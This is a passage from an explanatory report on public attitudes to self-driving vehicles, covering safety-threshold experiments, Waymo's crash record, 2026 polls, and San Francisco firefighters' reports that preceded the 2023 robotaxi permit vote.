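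Participants also wanted a human taxi driver to be safer than 68% of drivers. That is 18 percentage points above an average driver, who would be at 50%, compared with the 29 points above average they wanted from a self-driving vehicle. About three-fifths of the demand for better-than-average safety therefore applied to human drivers too.

Shariff and colleagues asked only about riding in self-driving vehicles, not about allowing them on the road. Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, asked an online sample of American drivers about both. Most wanted self-driving cars to be safer than they believed they were as drivers, whether to feel reasonably safe as a passenger, to buy one or to allow them on public roads. People seem to apply their personal standard even to vehicles they would never use.

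Few of these participants can have encountered the vehicles they were asked about. The studies also reveal little about how people judge the drivers around them. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (2026) points out that research on acceptance has concentrated on how risky people find the machines and largely neglected how risky they find other drivers. Someone who thinks local driving is getting worse might accept a less safe self-driving vehicle.

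### Why people ask for so much

One explanation is that people compare the vehicle with themselves and overrate their own driving. In the second study by Shariff and colleagues, the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers, although the true median must be 50%. People who rated their own driving more highly wanted safer vehicles. According to The MIT Press Reader's *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?*, those who thought they were 10% better than average were satisfied with cars that were 10% safer, while those who thought they were 70% to 95% better wanted cars that eliminate about 90% of accidents.

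The third study tested whether overconfidence causes people to demand safer self-driving cars. The researchers told half the participants that most people overrate themselves, including as drivers. Their ratings of their own driving fell from the 73rd percentile to the 61st. They also became less demanding of human taxi drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars did not change detectably. So correcting people's view of their own driving, at least in this way, doesn't make them accept less safe self-driving cars. Part of the original link between self-ratings and safety demands may come from the survey format, because someone who drags one slider to the right may do the same with the next.

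Algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it performs as well as a person or better, could also explain the 11-point gap between the self-driving car and the taxi driver. Psychologists first found it in tasks such as predicting students' results. Liu, Wang and Vincent found a similar gap when they described a taxi as safe as the average human driver to 292 Chinese students. Those who read that it was self-driving trusted it less (5.4 out of 10 against 6.4) and found its risk less acceptable (4.7 against 5.4).

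In the analysis, lower trust accounted for the difference in acceptable risk. However, the students may not have believed the safety figure. A human driver of average safety is easy to imagine, but someone has to prove that a machine is that safe. The experiment cannot distinguish reluctance to rely on an unproven claim from prejudice against machines.

The same students reported much more fear and dread of the self-driving taxi (6.3 against 4.0), as Slovic's work on unfamiliar and uncontrollable hazards would predict. Dread did not explain why they found the risk less acceptable, but in a repeat of the study with 273 Korean students, it explained much of their reluctance to ride. Dread was still higher for the self-driving taxi when it was five times as safe (5.4 against 3.5). A large safety improvement may therefore persuade people that the vehicles are acceptable on the road without making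 them want to ride in one. Culture matters too, as Khan found that Japanese respondents wanted more assurance of safety than Israeli respondents before they would accept the vehicles.

People may also want self-driving vehicles to be safer because they expect to blame a machine more than a person for the same crash. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* describes experiments with six simulated crashes, identical except for whether a person or a machine was driving. In five of them, participants blamed the self-driving vehicle more and trusted it less. In the sixth, the result reversed sharply, and a follow-up experiment traced this to how far a human driver could have been expected to foresee the incident.

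That reversal shows that people do not hold machines to a higher standard in every case. They seem to blame whichever driver, human or machine, they think should have coped, based on what they believe each is good at. Some of those beliefs are wrong, which gives the deficit model some support here, because better information about what the vehicles can do could make the blame fairer. However, blame after a crash differs from a safety threshold set beforehand, and the experiments did not measure how one affects the other.

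Companies may have added to the problem by promising safety. Shariff and colleagues cite experiments by Koehler and Gershoff on betrayal, the feeling that something meant to protect you has hurt you. Many participants preferred a vaccine that failed 2% of the time to one that failed 1% of the time but had a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself, even though the second would leave fewer people worse off. If people see self-driving vehicles as safety devices, they may react to a death caused by one as they do to harm caused by a vaccine.

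### What experts mean by safe

Advocates of early deployment treat safety as a rate of deaths, but many engineers do not. Between 2019 and 2021 the Driverless Futures project interviewed 50 developers, researchers and policymakers in Britain, the United States and the rest of Europe, and found that they held two competing ideas of safety.

Some people judged a vehicle's safety by its record, counting miles, crashes and the times a safety driver had to take over. One AI researcher expected self-driving cars to become three, then five, then ten times safer than human drivers, until governments made them compulsory. Others in the industry doubted these measures. Someone at a large carmaker said that a hundred miles along a straight road prove almost nothing, and another researcher said that no number of miles in the Nevada desert would help him in London.

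Others, mostly people with experience of safety-critical systems, consider a vehicle safe if its makers can explain why it behaves as it does, what happens when a part fails and how they tested it. One engineer wanted a named person in the company to sign off the system, and thought that nobody could do so for a neural network whose decisions they could not explain. Another wanted developers to start by assuming that the vehicle will kill someone and then look for ways that could happen.

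An AI specialist at a start-up replied that doctors use vaccines based on statistics, even though no one can predict what a vaccine will do in each patient. The comparison is helpful, but it is a reason not to rely only on miles driven, because regulators approve vaccines after controlled trials and inspect how companies make them. Statistics are also weakest when a vehicle is new, which is when regulators have to decide. Design evidence can fill that gap, although a well-designed vehicle can still crash more often than its makers expected.

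Experts disagree about whether the vehicles are safe enough because they look at different evidence. They also disagree about how safe the vehicles need to be. One investor interviewed thought they would have to be about ten times safer than human drivers, because society would not tolerate machines killing 40,000 Americans a year. That is a higher level of safety than the Chinese and Korean respondents asked for.

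### Is it a mistake to ask for more than average safety?

Those who think so point to the avoidable deaths. In a hypothetical city where human drivers kill 100 people a year and self-driving vehicles could take over a quarter of the driving, allowing vehicles that are 10% safer would save 2.5 lives a year. If the city instead waited ten years for vehicles that are five times as safe, it would then save 20 lives a year, but it would lose the 25 lives that the earlier vehicles would have saved in the meantime.

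The estimate depends on how early deployment affects progress. If road experience brings the better vehicles forward by three years, admitting the 10% safer vehicles early saves about 78 lives over the decade. If an early crash instead leads the city to ban the vehicles after two years and delays the better ones by three, early admission saves 5 lives and then loses 60. The direct benefit of the 10% safer vehicles is small, so the case for admitting them depends mainly on whether early use speeds up improvement or provokes a backlash. In *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles* (2017), Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan treat overreaction to accidents as an obstacle to overcome, but a city that expects such a reaction still has to plan for it, whether or not it is rational.

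There are also reasons to ask for more than average safety that do not depend on bias. One is that the danger can shift from one group of road users to another. In the table, vehicles that are 10% safer overall kill 50% more pedestrians and cyclists than human drivers did. The last column gives the worst case for pedestrians and cyclists if the vehicles are five times as safe as human drivers.

| Deaths a year in an invented city | Human drivers | Self-driving, 10% safer | Self-driving, five times as safe |
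|---|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 70 | 45 | 0 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 30 | 45 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 20 |

Vehicles five times as safe would kill fewer pedestrians and cyclists than human drivers do now, even if everyone they killed were a pedestrian or cyclist. A high threshold therefore protects people who never chose the risk, but only crudely. A rule that no group of road users may become worse off would protect them directly, and could allow vehicles that are less than five times as safe.

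Careful drivers also gain less than the average suggests. Goodall (2021), of the Virginia Transportation Research Council, notes that the average crash rate includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a vehicle that matches it is less safe than a sober driver, though safer than a drunk one. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol is involved in 41% of fatal crashes. If drunk driving makes up only a small share of miles, the rate for everyone else is about 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 1.09 overall. A self-driving vehicle that is 10% safer than average has a rate of 0.98, about 50% worse than the sober rate. Some of the alcohol-related crashes would have happened anyway, so the sober rate is probably somewhat higher, but a passenger who switches from a sober taxi driver to such a vehicle could well be less safe.

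The risk of dying in a crash also differs by age and sex. Open Road Law Blog's *Driverless vehicles will be here as soon as they are safe enough* (2019) cites American figures for 2017, when 26.3 of every 100,000 men aged 20 to 24 died in vehicle crashes, compared with 6.2 of every 100,000 women aged 60 to 64. If self-driving vehicles brought both groups to 10 deaths per 100,000, the young men's risk would fall by 62% and the older women's would rise by 61%. The figures partly reflect how much each group travels, and the women would also benefit from sharing the road with fewer reckless drivers.

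This is a good reason for a careful driver not to switch, but a weaker reason to keep everyone else from using the vehicles. It also supports only a moderate safety threshold, because a vehicle that matched sober drivers would be about 1.7 times as safe as the average driver, well short of four or five times.

Uncertainty about the vehicles' true death rate is a better reason to demand a large safety margin. Suppose a fleet has driven 500 million miles, over which human drivers would have killed between five and six people. If the fleet has killed five, its recorded death rate is about 8% lower than the human rate, but its true rate could plausibly be almost twice as high as the human one. If it has killed one, its recorded rate is about a fifth of the human rate, and there is less than a 5% chance that vehicles as deadly as human drivers would have done so well. People who insist on a wide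 margin may be sensibly allowing for limited data, even if they wouldn't describe it that way. That allowance should shrink as miles accumulate, but nothing in the experiments suggests that people's demands would.

Finally, companies profit from the vehicles while other road users share the danger. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles a year and earns 50 cents of profit a mile. If it is 10% safer than human drivers, it saves about one life every nine years, during which the company makes $450 million. If it is five times as safe, it saves a life about every 14 months. Passengers also benefit from the rides, and profit funds the improvements that RAND's scenarios depend on. But if the fleet is only 10% safer, the public's safety gain is small compared with the company's profit, and people asked to share their streets can reasonably want better terms.

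## American robotaxis in 2025 and 2026: crash records and public doubt

People in the experiments on acceptable safety had to imagine a self-driving vehicle with a given crash rate, but Americans can now look up the rate published by Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company. It is lower than many people in those experiments asked for. Yet most Americans told pollsters in 2026 that they would be uncomfortable riding in a self-driving car. If the deficit model is right, these people don't know Waymo's record and would feel differently if they did.

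### How Waymo compares itself with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They had been in about 183 crashes with a reported injury, 841 (82%) fewer than the company would expect of human drivers over the same distance.

Waymo counts its crashes from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. It includes every crash with a reported injury, whoever was at fault and whoever was hurt. Its researchers base the crash rate for human drivers on police records and official mileage estimates from the same areas, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways.

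Researchers comparing robotaxis with human drivers count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi company logs only its own vehicles and miles, so the second rate is the fair comparison. The researchers also raise the human injury rate, because police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes. They give more weight to human crash rates in the districts where robotaxis drive most, because dense districts have more crashes.

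Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.56, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower. Waymo's vehicles also had 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag, and Waymo does not correct the airbag figures for unreported crashes.

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction |
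|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's crash rate varies fairly little between cities, but the human rate in San Francisco is more than three times the rate in Phoenix. The robotaxis compare best with human drivers in San Francisco mainly because the estimated human rate there is so high. The percentage for any one city is therefore less certain than the overall result.

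Waymo's vehicles are about 5.6 times as safe as human drivers, measured by injuries. The Chinese and Korean respondents who judged acceptable crash rates wanted self-driving vehicles to be 2.4 and 4.0 times as safe, respectively, on that measure. The lower risk extends to people outside the vehicle. Waymo's vehicles had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with about 93 expected for human drivers, and 9 with cyclists, compared with about 65.

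### Who has checked the figures

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Waymo's first 56.7 million miles in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. This is Waymo's own research, but the company posts its crash list and mileage so that others can repeat the calculation.

Insurance claims provide a check independent of police records. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, examined claims over 25 million miles of Waymo driving and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human-driven cars in general. The reduction was 90% compared with human drivers in the newest cars, so little of Waymo's advantage comes from running a modern fleet.

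The most independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, took the crash reports that self-driving companies had filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. These included 64 crashes involving a Waymo vehicle with no human driver. Those vehicles had covered about 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years.

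That is a 68% reduction. For injury crashes alone, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an 81% reduction, close to Waymo's own figure. The results vary by city. Waymo's rate of reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. These rates include crashes that only damaged vehicles, so they are consistent with Waymo's 90% reduction in San Francisco injury crashes, but they suggest that its advantage is smaller in minor collisions.

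Even this check relied on Waymo for crash descriptions and mileage. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, which Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other robotaxi companies publish little or no mileage data, so nobody outside them can calculate their crash rates. Teoh and colleagues limit their result to the vehicles they studied and say that reading each report by hand will become unworkable as fleets grow.

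### What the record cannot yet show

By Kalra and Paddock's reasoning, 271 million miles is too few to establish how often the vehicles kill people. Human drivers would have killed about three people over that distance, and equally deadly vehicles would have about a one in five chance of causing one death or none. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison of deaths and doesn't publish a separate figure for them.

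Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries. Its vehicles had about 3 such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. This is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but not proof, because a robotaxi's serious crashes might be more or less often fatal than a human driver's. The count could also rise, since Waymo takes the severity from police reports and marks it as unknown if it can't get the report in time.

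Waymo has also simulated fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, replacing one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82% of the crashes when it replaced the other driver. A company's simulation of its own product is weaker evidence than data from real driving.

Waymo's injury rate is 82% lower than the average driver's, but the reduction is smaller when compared with sober drivers. If sober drivers have an injury rate 40% below the average, roughly as they do for deaths, Waymo's rate is still about 70% lower than theirs. Waymo does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night, and none of its cities has much snow. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, even if the vehicle contributed to them.

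Crash rates also leave out incidents that don't end in a crash. Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site, notes that Waymo's vehicles have driven into flooded streets, passed stopped school buses and got in the way of emergency vehicles. People who have seen these incidents know something about the vehicles that the 82% figure doesn't cover.

### What the polls of 2026 found

Most pollsters use the word "driverless". When the Pew Research Center (2026) asked people about past rides, it defined a driverless car as "a car that drives itself without a driver." *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports the results. *Rise of the Machines* (USC Schaeffer Center, 2026) reports a University of Southern California survey of Los Angeles County, and *Driverless Cars* (YouGov, 2026) reports a survey of a national sample. *Poll* (FOX 4, 2026) describes an advocacy group's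 poll of three Texas cities.

Outside the United States, YouGov surveyed Londoners for the Greater London Authority (GLA, *Autonomous Vehicles Polling*, 2026). Liaison Strategies ran a telephone poll in Toronto, where Waymo began testing in October (Wilson, *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey*, 2026).

| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
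| Bishop | 17–23 February, 5,119 US adults | "How comfortable would you be riding in a driverless car?" | 7% extremely or very, 16% somewhat, 71% not too or not at all |
| USC Schaeffer Center | 20 February–10 May, 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County | How safe from accidents or injuries is each way of travelling? | 9% call robotaxis safe, 12% Uber or Lyft, 27% private cars |
| YouGov | 1–5 May, 1,112 US adult citizens | "Which do you think is currently safer to ride in?" | 65% a car with an average driver, 7% a driverless car |
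| FOX 4 | Published 19 June, Austin, Dallas and Houston | Are the vehicles safe? | 36% say yes in Austin, 25% in Dallas, 22% in Houston |
| GLA | 12–19 June, 1,053 London adults | Support or oppose the vehicles in London? | 29% support, 42% oppose |
| Wilson | 14–15 November, 1,000 Toronto residents | Allow paid rides with no human driver? | 36% support, 51% oppose |

Los Angeles residents were nearly as doubtful about Uber and Lyft as about robotaxis, and the three-point gap could be due to chance. So they may not think robotaxis are worse than other hired cars, but they haven't noticed that Waymo has far fewer injury crashes than the county's drivers.

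Americans are also wary of meeting the vehicles on foot. In YouGov's poll, 61% thought a car with an average driver would be safer to meet at a crosswalk, and 11% chose the self-driving car. Respondents to the British survey of 2016 judged a self-driving car less risky for pedestrians than a human-driven one, though the countries and questions differ. The American view contradicts the evidence, since crashes that injure pedestrians are among those Waymo has reduced most.

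In November, YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* ranked Britons as the most wary, with 73% uneasy. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners feel uncomfortable with the vehicles but tend to expect them to become as safe as human-driven cars one day. In *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, Broderick (2026) reported for Scripps News in October that Americans may be warming to the vehicles, although many are not ready to give up the wheel completely.

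### Crash fears, rules, human drivers and jobs

In YouGov's May poll, 65% thought a human-driven car was safer than a robotaxi, while 51% opposed allowing robotaxis locally, so at least 14% of the sample thought robotaxis were less safe but did not oppose them. People can also oppose robotaxis for reasons other than fear of a crash.

YouGov asked about the disadvantages of a robotaxi compared with a taxi that has a driver, and let respondents choose as many as they liked. Technical malfunctions and job losses were each chosen by 59%. The GLA let Londoners choose only three worries, and 48% chose the vehicle's response to unexpected situations, 41% the danger of collisions and 25% jobs. The two countries may differ, but it also seems likely that many people care about drivers' jobs and still put safety first when they have to choose.

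Demand for rules is broader than opposition to robotaxis. In the American poll, 71% wanted more regulation and 6% wanted less. In the Texas cities, 80–83% wanted companies to be required to report all collisions to government agencies. NHTSA already requires crash reports, though a 2025 amendment relaxed the requirement for minor crashes. The serious gap is in mileage data, because it is hard to judge risk from a list of crashes without it. Few members of the public could be expected to know this, but their wish for better reporting agrees with the IIHS, whose president, David Harkey, thinks the present system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

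Toronto respondents preferred cars with a human driver. While 64% supported Waymo's tests with someone behind the wheel, 36% supported paid rides without a driver. If both rides cost $20 and arrived at the same time, 71% would take the car with a driver and 15% the Waymo. With the Waymo $5 cheaper, its share rose to 27%, but nearly 60% still chose the driver. The preference was even stronger in YouGov polls elsewhere. With price and convenience equal, 78% of Americans chose a human driver in August 2025, as did 85% of Britons in a similar poll.

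This preference is partly about help and company, since 49% of Americans in the May poll named the lack of human assistance as a drawback. But a driver can also be a threat. In Los Angeles, 21% of women called robotaxis safe from harassment or crime, while only 13% said the same of Uber and Lyft. Men rated the two about equally. These women have a good reason to prefer robotaxis, apart from how well the cars drive.

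Americans were concerned about jobs before most of them had encountered a robotaxi. HealthDay (2026) reports a University of California San Diego analysis of 4,631 Americans whom Pew surveyed in late 2021. Of these, 85% expected widespread use of self-driving vehicles to eliminate jobs, and nearly 46% expected it to widen the income gap. Crash statistics cannot show whether these expectations are correct.

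### Rides, knowledge and changes of mind

Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices, responded to the IIHS study broadly in line with the deficit model. He wanted people to judge the vehicles by data, "not by overreactions caused by a single viral video." Some survey evidence supports his view.

The strongest divide in opinion is between people who have ridden in a self-driving vehicle and people who haven't. Batur and Pendyala found that 72% of past riders would be comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of everyone else. Pew counted only people who were extremely or very comfortable, and found 40% of past riders and 5% of others. Past riders were also about three times as likely to trust AI-powered transport to be more reliable. Having a local service may also make people more accepting. Kothari, in *Americans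 Are Warming Up To Robotaxis*, describes a survey in which people in Waymo's cities were more accepting than people elsewhere. Among the three Texas cities, Waymo has operated longest in Austin, which also had the highest share of people who thought the vehicles safe.

These people chose whether to ride, however, and those who were already comfortable were more likely to try it, so selection could in principle explain the whole gap. In the survey by Batur and Pendyala, 7% of adults had ridden. If riding had changed nobody's mind, about 20% of the comfortable people and 3% of the rest must have chosen to ride. People who already liked the idea would only need to have been about eight times as likely to try it, a large but not absurd difference. Adults aged 25 to 44 were more than eleven times as likely to have ridden as those over 65, and younger adults were also more comfortable.

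Riding itself probably causes some of the gap, because a smooth trip shows people what a trip is like. But it is poor evidence about rare crashes, since a person could take a thousand uneventful rides in a vehicle twice as deadly as a human driver. If riding does make people more accepting, the reason may be that the vehicle becomes familiar, as seems to have happened with the demonstration buses in Hiroshima, and not that they learn the crash rate.

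YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025) found that 25% of Americans were enthusiastic about the development of self-driving cars in September 2025. By May 2026, the share was 32%. Over the same months, the share who expected widespread use to increase deaths and injuries fell from 42% to 34%. But it had also been 34% in a YouGov poll from spring 2025, so the fall may only have reversed a rise over the summer.

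Some evidence against the deficit model comes from Americans learning more about self-driving cars without becoming more confident in them. Pavlov (2026), in *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in*, reports an annual study by the research company J.D. Power. In 2026, 58% of Americans correctly defined full automation, up from 43% two years earlier, but the study's confidence index did not change. Fewer than one in four were comfortable with riding in a self-driving car. This is a weak test of the model, because people can learn what "fully automated" means without learning anything about crashes.

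The Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, a market research group, surveyed 2,081 Americans in March 2026 and found that 53% were unwilling to use a robotaxi. hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* reports that trust stayed limited even when the pollsters asked people to suppose that the vehicles were completely safe. If people accepted that premise, their remaining reluctance can't come from fear of a crash. Some of them probably didn't accept it, as with the students who read about a self-driving taxi of average safety.

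YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that Americans' impression of the company worsened during 2026 while more of them said they would consider using it. The people whose impression worsened may not be the ones newly considering a ride, since a robotaxi that serves one resident may block another's driveway. The deficit model does not easily explain this pattern, because it implies that a company should gain goodwill as more people know about it and consider using it.

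### Missing information, distrust and values

The public is probably mistaken about crash risk largely because it lacks information. In YouGov's May poll, only 21% expected widespread use of self-driving cars to reduce deaths and injuries, and 29% were unsure. Few of these people can have known Waymo's figures. The question about self-driving cars in general was also harder to answer than the question about Waymo, because a "driverless car" could belong to a company with no public crash rate. Better information would justify confidence in Waymo's vehicles on the streets where they have driven, but not the same confidence in every self-driving vehicle.

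Distrust of the source matters because nearly all the information the public could get about Waymo's safety comes originally from Waymo. It is reasonable to discount a company's account of its own product, and the IIHS shares part of this concern. It is harder to say how many people doubt the technology for this reason. Only 17% of Londoners would trust the companies to collect and analyse their personal data, but trusting a company with data differs from believing its crash rate. In the Driverless Futures survey, about half of the British public had medium or high confidence in the companies' decisions. A useful experiment would show two groups the same crash figures, naming Waymo as the source to one group and the IIHS to the other. If the groups responded differently, the companies could not close that part of the gap by publishing more of their own statistics.

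The remaining differences are mostly about values. Batur and Pendyala found that three in four Americans want communities to have a say in how transport uses AI, and as many want to be able to take manual control if something goes wrong. People with experience of riding in the vehicles were more enthusiastic about them than people without it, but just as likely to want these things, which is the best evidence in the polls against the deficit model. People can want a say whatever they think the risk is, although the survey statement is easy to agree with.

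Some opponents of robotaxis know the safety record well. Fitzgerald (2026), writing in Streetsblog, a transport news site, accepted the IIHS result but argued that human drivers are far too low a standard, that robotaxis add traffic, and that public transport would save more lives. Each mile that a Waymo vehicle drives in place of a human-driven car reduces expected injuries, and Waymo could drive up to 5.6 miles for each human-driven mile it replaced before injury crashes increased. But a passenger who would otherwise have taken the bus takes no human-driven car off the road, so the robotaxi's trip adds a small risk. Whether robotaxis make a city safer therefore depends on how their passengers would otherwise have travelled, which Waymo's per-mile comparison does not measure.

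## San Francisco in 2022 and 2023: what firefighters and residents reported

In April 2022, San Francisco's firefighters began recording incidents that crash rates leave out, such as self-driving vehicles getting in the way of fire engines. Their reports became central to a dispute between the city, which wanted to slow down the robotaxi companies, and the state of California, which had the power to do so.

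The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether and where a company's vehicles may drive themselves on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses companies to carry passengers. The Standard (2023), a local news outlet, reported that the city could give the vehicles parking tickets but had no say over how they operated. In June 2022 the CPUC gave Cruise, a General Motors company, the state's first permit to charge for driverless rides. It covered 30 cars on selected streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.

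### The fire department's log

Early on the morning of 5 April 2022, a fire engine on its way to a fire met a rubbish truck stopped in its lane. The engine would normally have gone round, but a Cruise car with nobody in the driver's seat came the other way and stopped exactly alongside the truck. The engine was stuck until the rubbish collector ran back and moved the truck. An officer described the delay on a standard form for senior staff, and the San Francisco Fire Department's *Unusual Occurrence* (2023) brings together the forms that followed. These are some of the later entries:

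| Date | What the officer reported | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April 2023 | A Cruise car crept into a fire scene, close to firefighters and a hose, until a firefighter chocked its wheel | The company took 8–10 minutes to back it out |
| 25 April 2023 | A Waymo car met a ladder truck head-on in a one-lane street; the remote operator said "yes, I understand", but the car stayed where it was | The truck reversed and took another street |
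| 9 May 2023 | A Waymo car stopped behind a ladder truck that was backing into its station, and remote staff could not reverse it | The truck drove round the block |
| 5 June 2023 | A Waymo car blocked Engine 2 in its station during an urgent call to someone short of breath | More than 2 minutes lost |
| 7 June 2023 | A Waymo car blocked Engine 2 again, during another medical call | More than 8 minutes lost |

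None of these incidents involved a collision, and the companies had to report only crashes. Crash rates therefore leave out events such as a fire engine being trapped in its station for eight minutes.

The officers had no training in self-driving software, but they knew how emergencies work. This is experience-based expertise, and some of it is hard for outsiders to guess. When a Cruise car stopped close behind an engine in April 2023, the officer pointed out that if it had stopped behind a ladder truck, the crew might not have been able to get the wooden ladders out. In an application to the CPUC, San Francisco (2023) explained that when a car drives over an empty hose, the hose can catch in the wheels and sweep firefighters off their feet, while a full hose can burst and cut off the water. The companies expected crews to phone them about a stuck car, but most firefighters don't carry phones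 on emergency calls.

The log is weak evidence of how often such incidents happened. In late April 2023 a senior officer suspected that crews were leaving many out and told battalion chiefs to make sure they were written up. Mission Local (2023), a neighbourhood news site, counted about 55 reports by August, most written since May. Some of that rise probably came from the instruction and some from the companies' growing fleets. The log also has no comparable figure for human drivers, who block fire engines too, as the driver of the rubbish truck did. The officers recorded no injuries up to early June 2023, and several of the delayed calls turned out to be false alarms or ended before the crew was needed.

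The officers' observations also deserve more weight than their explanations. One wrote that the cars had become more aggressive around fire crews because they were learning traffic patterns. That officer had watched a Cruise car try to squeeze past two parked fire vehicles, but could not have known what the software had learned.

Even a low rate of interference mattered, because the companies wanted many more vehicles. By early August 2023, the fire department had about 50 written reports of interference for the year, or roughly seven a month. Cruise had 390 self-driving cars, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, thought the city could absorb several thousand. With ten times as many vehicles and the same rate of interference per vehicle, the department could have expected more than two reports a day.

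### Transit staff, residents and disabled people

City officials kept a wider list of complaints from transit staff, other city workers and members of the public. The list included almost 600 incidents between June 2022 and June 2023, with a sharp rise from March 2023. Vehicles stopped without warning in traffic lanes, held up buses and trams, drove into construction zones and failed to follow the directions of people controlling traffic. The city argued that one 15-minute blockage could disrupt the timetable for hours and affect tens of thousands of riders, because many trams share the street with cars.

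The city admitted that the list depended on "happenstance reports", but it had no better source. Nobody required the companies to count unplanned stops, and the public could see only redacted versions of much of the data that the companies gave the state. At a meeting with the commission on 7 August 2023, Cruise revealed that it had sent staff to retrieve a stuck car 177 times, which took 14 minutes on average. The count left out cars that remote staff had moved.

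Vogt dismissed this as a 15-minute traffic delay set against a large public benefit. He had a point about commuters, but the fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, told the same meeting that a fire can double in size in a minute. Cruise's average did not distinguish delays that were trivial for commuters from those that could be disastrous for people waiting for a fire crew.

Disability organisations were divided. The American Council of the Blind, the National Federation of the Blind and the United Spinal Association supported Cruise's application. Senior and Disability Action, the California Council of the Blind and others wrote to the commission expressing interest, but worried that no rule required the service to be accessible and that the vehicles might not recognise disabled pedestrians. A blind person could benefit more than most people from a car that needs no driver, but could also be at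 greater risk if the car misjudges pedestrians.

### The vote of August 2023

At the 7 August meeting, Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (*Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, 2023) asked the commission to approve expansion in steps, and only as the companies showed with public data that they could keep out of the way of emergency crews. Darius Luttropp was the fire department's deputy chief.

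Waymo replied that it had trained more than 900 of the city's police and firefighters in how the technology works, how to cut a car's power and how to free someone trapped inside. This response fits the deficit model. Nicholson and colleagues answered that the training did not address the current problems, and that the cars and the companies' remote staff needed training instead. They asked for cars that could recognise caution tape, cones and fallen wires, for faster ways to keep cars out of an emergency area, and for fire crews to review the changes.

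Three days later, after more than five hours of public comment for and against, the commission approved both companies' expansion. It explained its decision on Cruise in *Resolution TL-19145* (CPUC, 2023) and on Waymo in *Resolution TL-19144* (CPUC, 2023). Both companies could already give free rides with nobody at the wheel anywhere in the city at any hour (CPUC announcement, 2023), so the vote mainly allowed them to charge for rides. But a company that earns money from each ride has a reason to run more cars, and the commission set no limit on fleet size.

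The commission called the incidents hazards to passengers and the public, and accepted that near misses can warn of serious accidents. But it described the city's reports as "anecdotes" that were not robust enough to change its conclusions. It credited Cruise with a good safety record; the company had reported five collisions under its fare permit, none with an injury.

This reasoning was partly circular. The reports were unsystematic because the state had never required the companies to record such incidents, and the commission was one of the few bodies that could have required it. The commission also treated the city's objections as policy arguments, which its rules did not accept as grounds for a protest, and left the vehicles' technical safety to the DMV. In the report's terms, the firefighters lacked social authority as well as cognitive authority. Even if the commissioners had believed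 every entry in the log, they could still have approved the permits because the companies met the existing rules, and three commissioners gave that as their reason.

One of the three, John Reynolds, also said the commission did not yet have the data to compare the vehicles with human drivers. The Frisc, a local news site, noted that he had been a senior lawyer at Cruise. Genevieve Shiroma, who voted against, called the finding of a good safety record short-sighted and wanted a better explanation of why the incidents kept happening. City officials had won a two-month delay, according to the Los Angeles Times (2023).

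The commission had better grounds for rejecting the city's crash statistics. City staff had concluded that Cruise's injury rate appeared to be much higher than that of average human drivers, based on four injury crashes in six months and an estimated 790,000 miles of driving. The commission replied that a safety driver had been on board in three of the four crashes, that another road user had hit the back of the Cruise car in three, and that a national average is a poor benchmark for city streets.

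Cruise's four crashes in 790,000 miles work out to about 5 per million miles. Waymo's current estimate for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 per million miles, though that figure was calculated differently. With so few crashes, Cruise's true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.4 to 13 per million miles, so the data justified neither the city's alarm nor the commission's confidence. The city had good evidence about fire scenes but weakened its case by adding poor evidence about crash rates.

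### The collisions that followed

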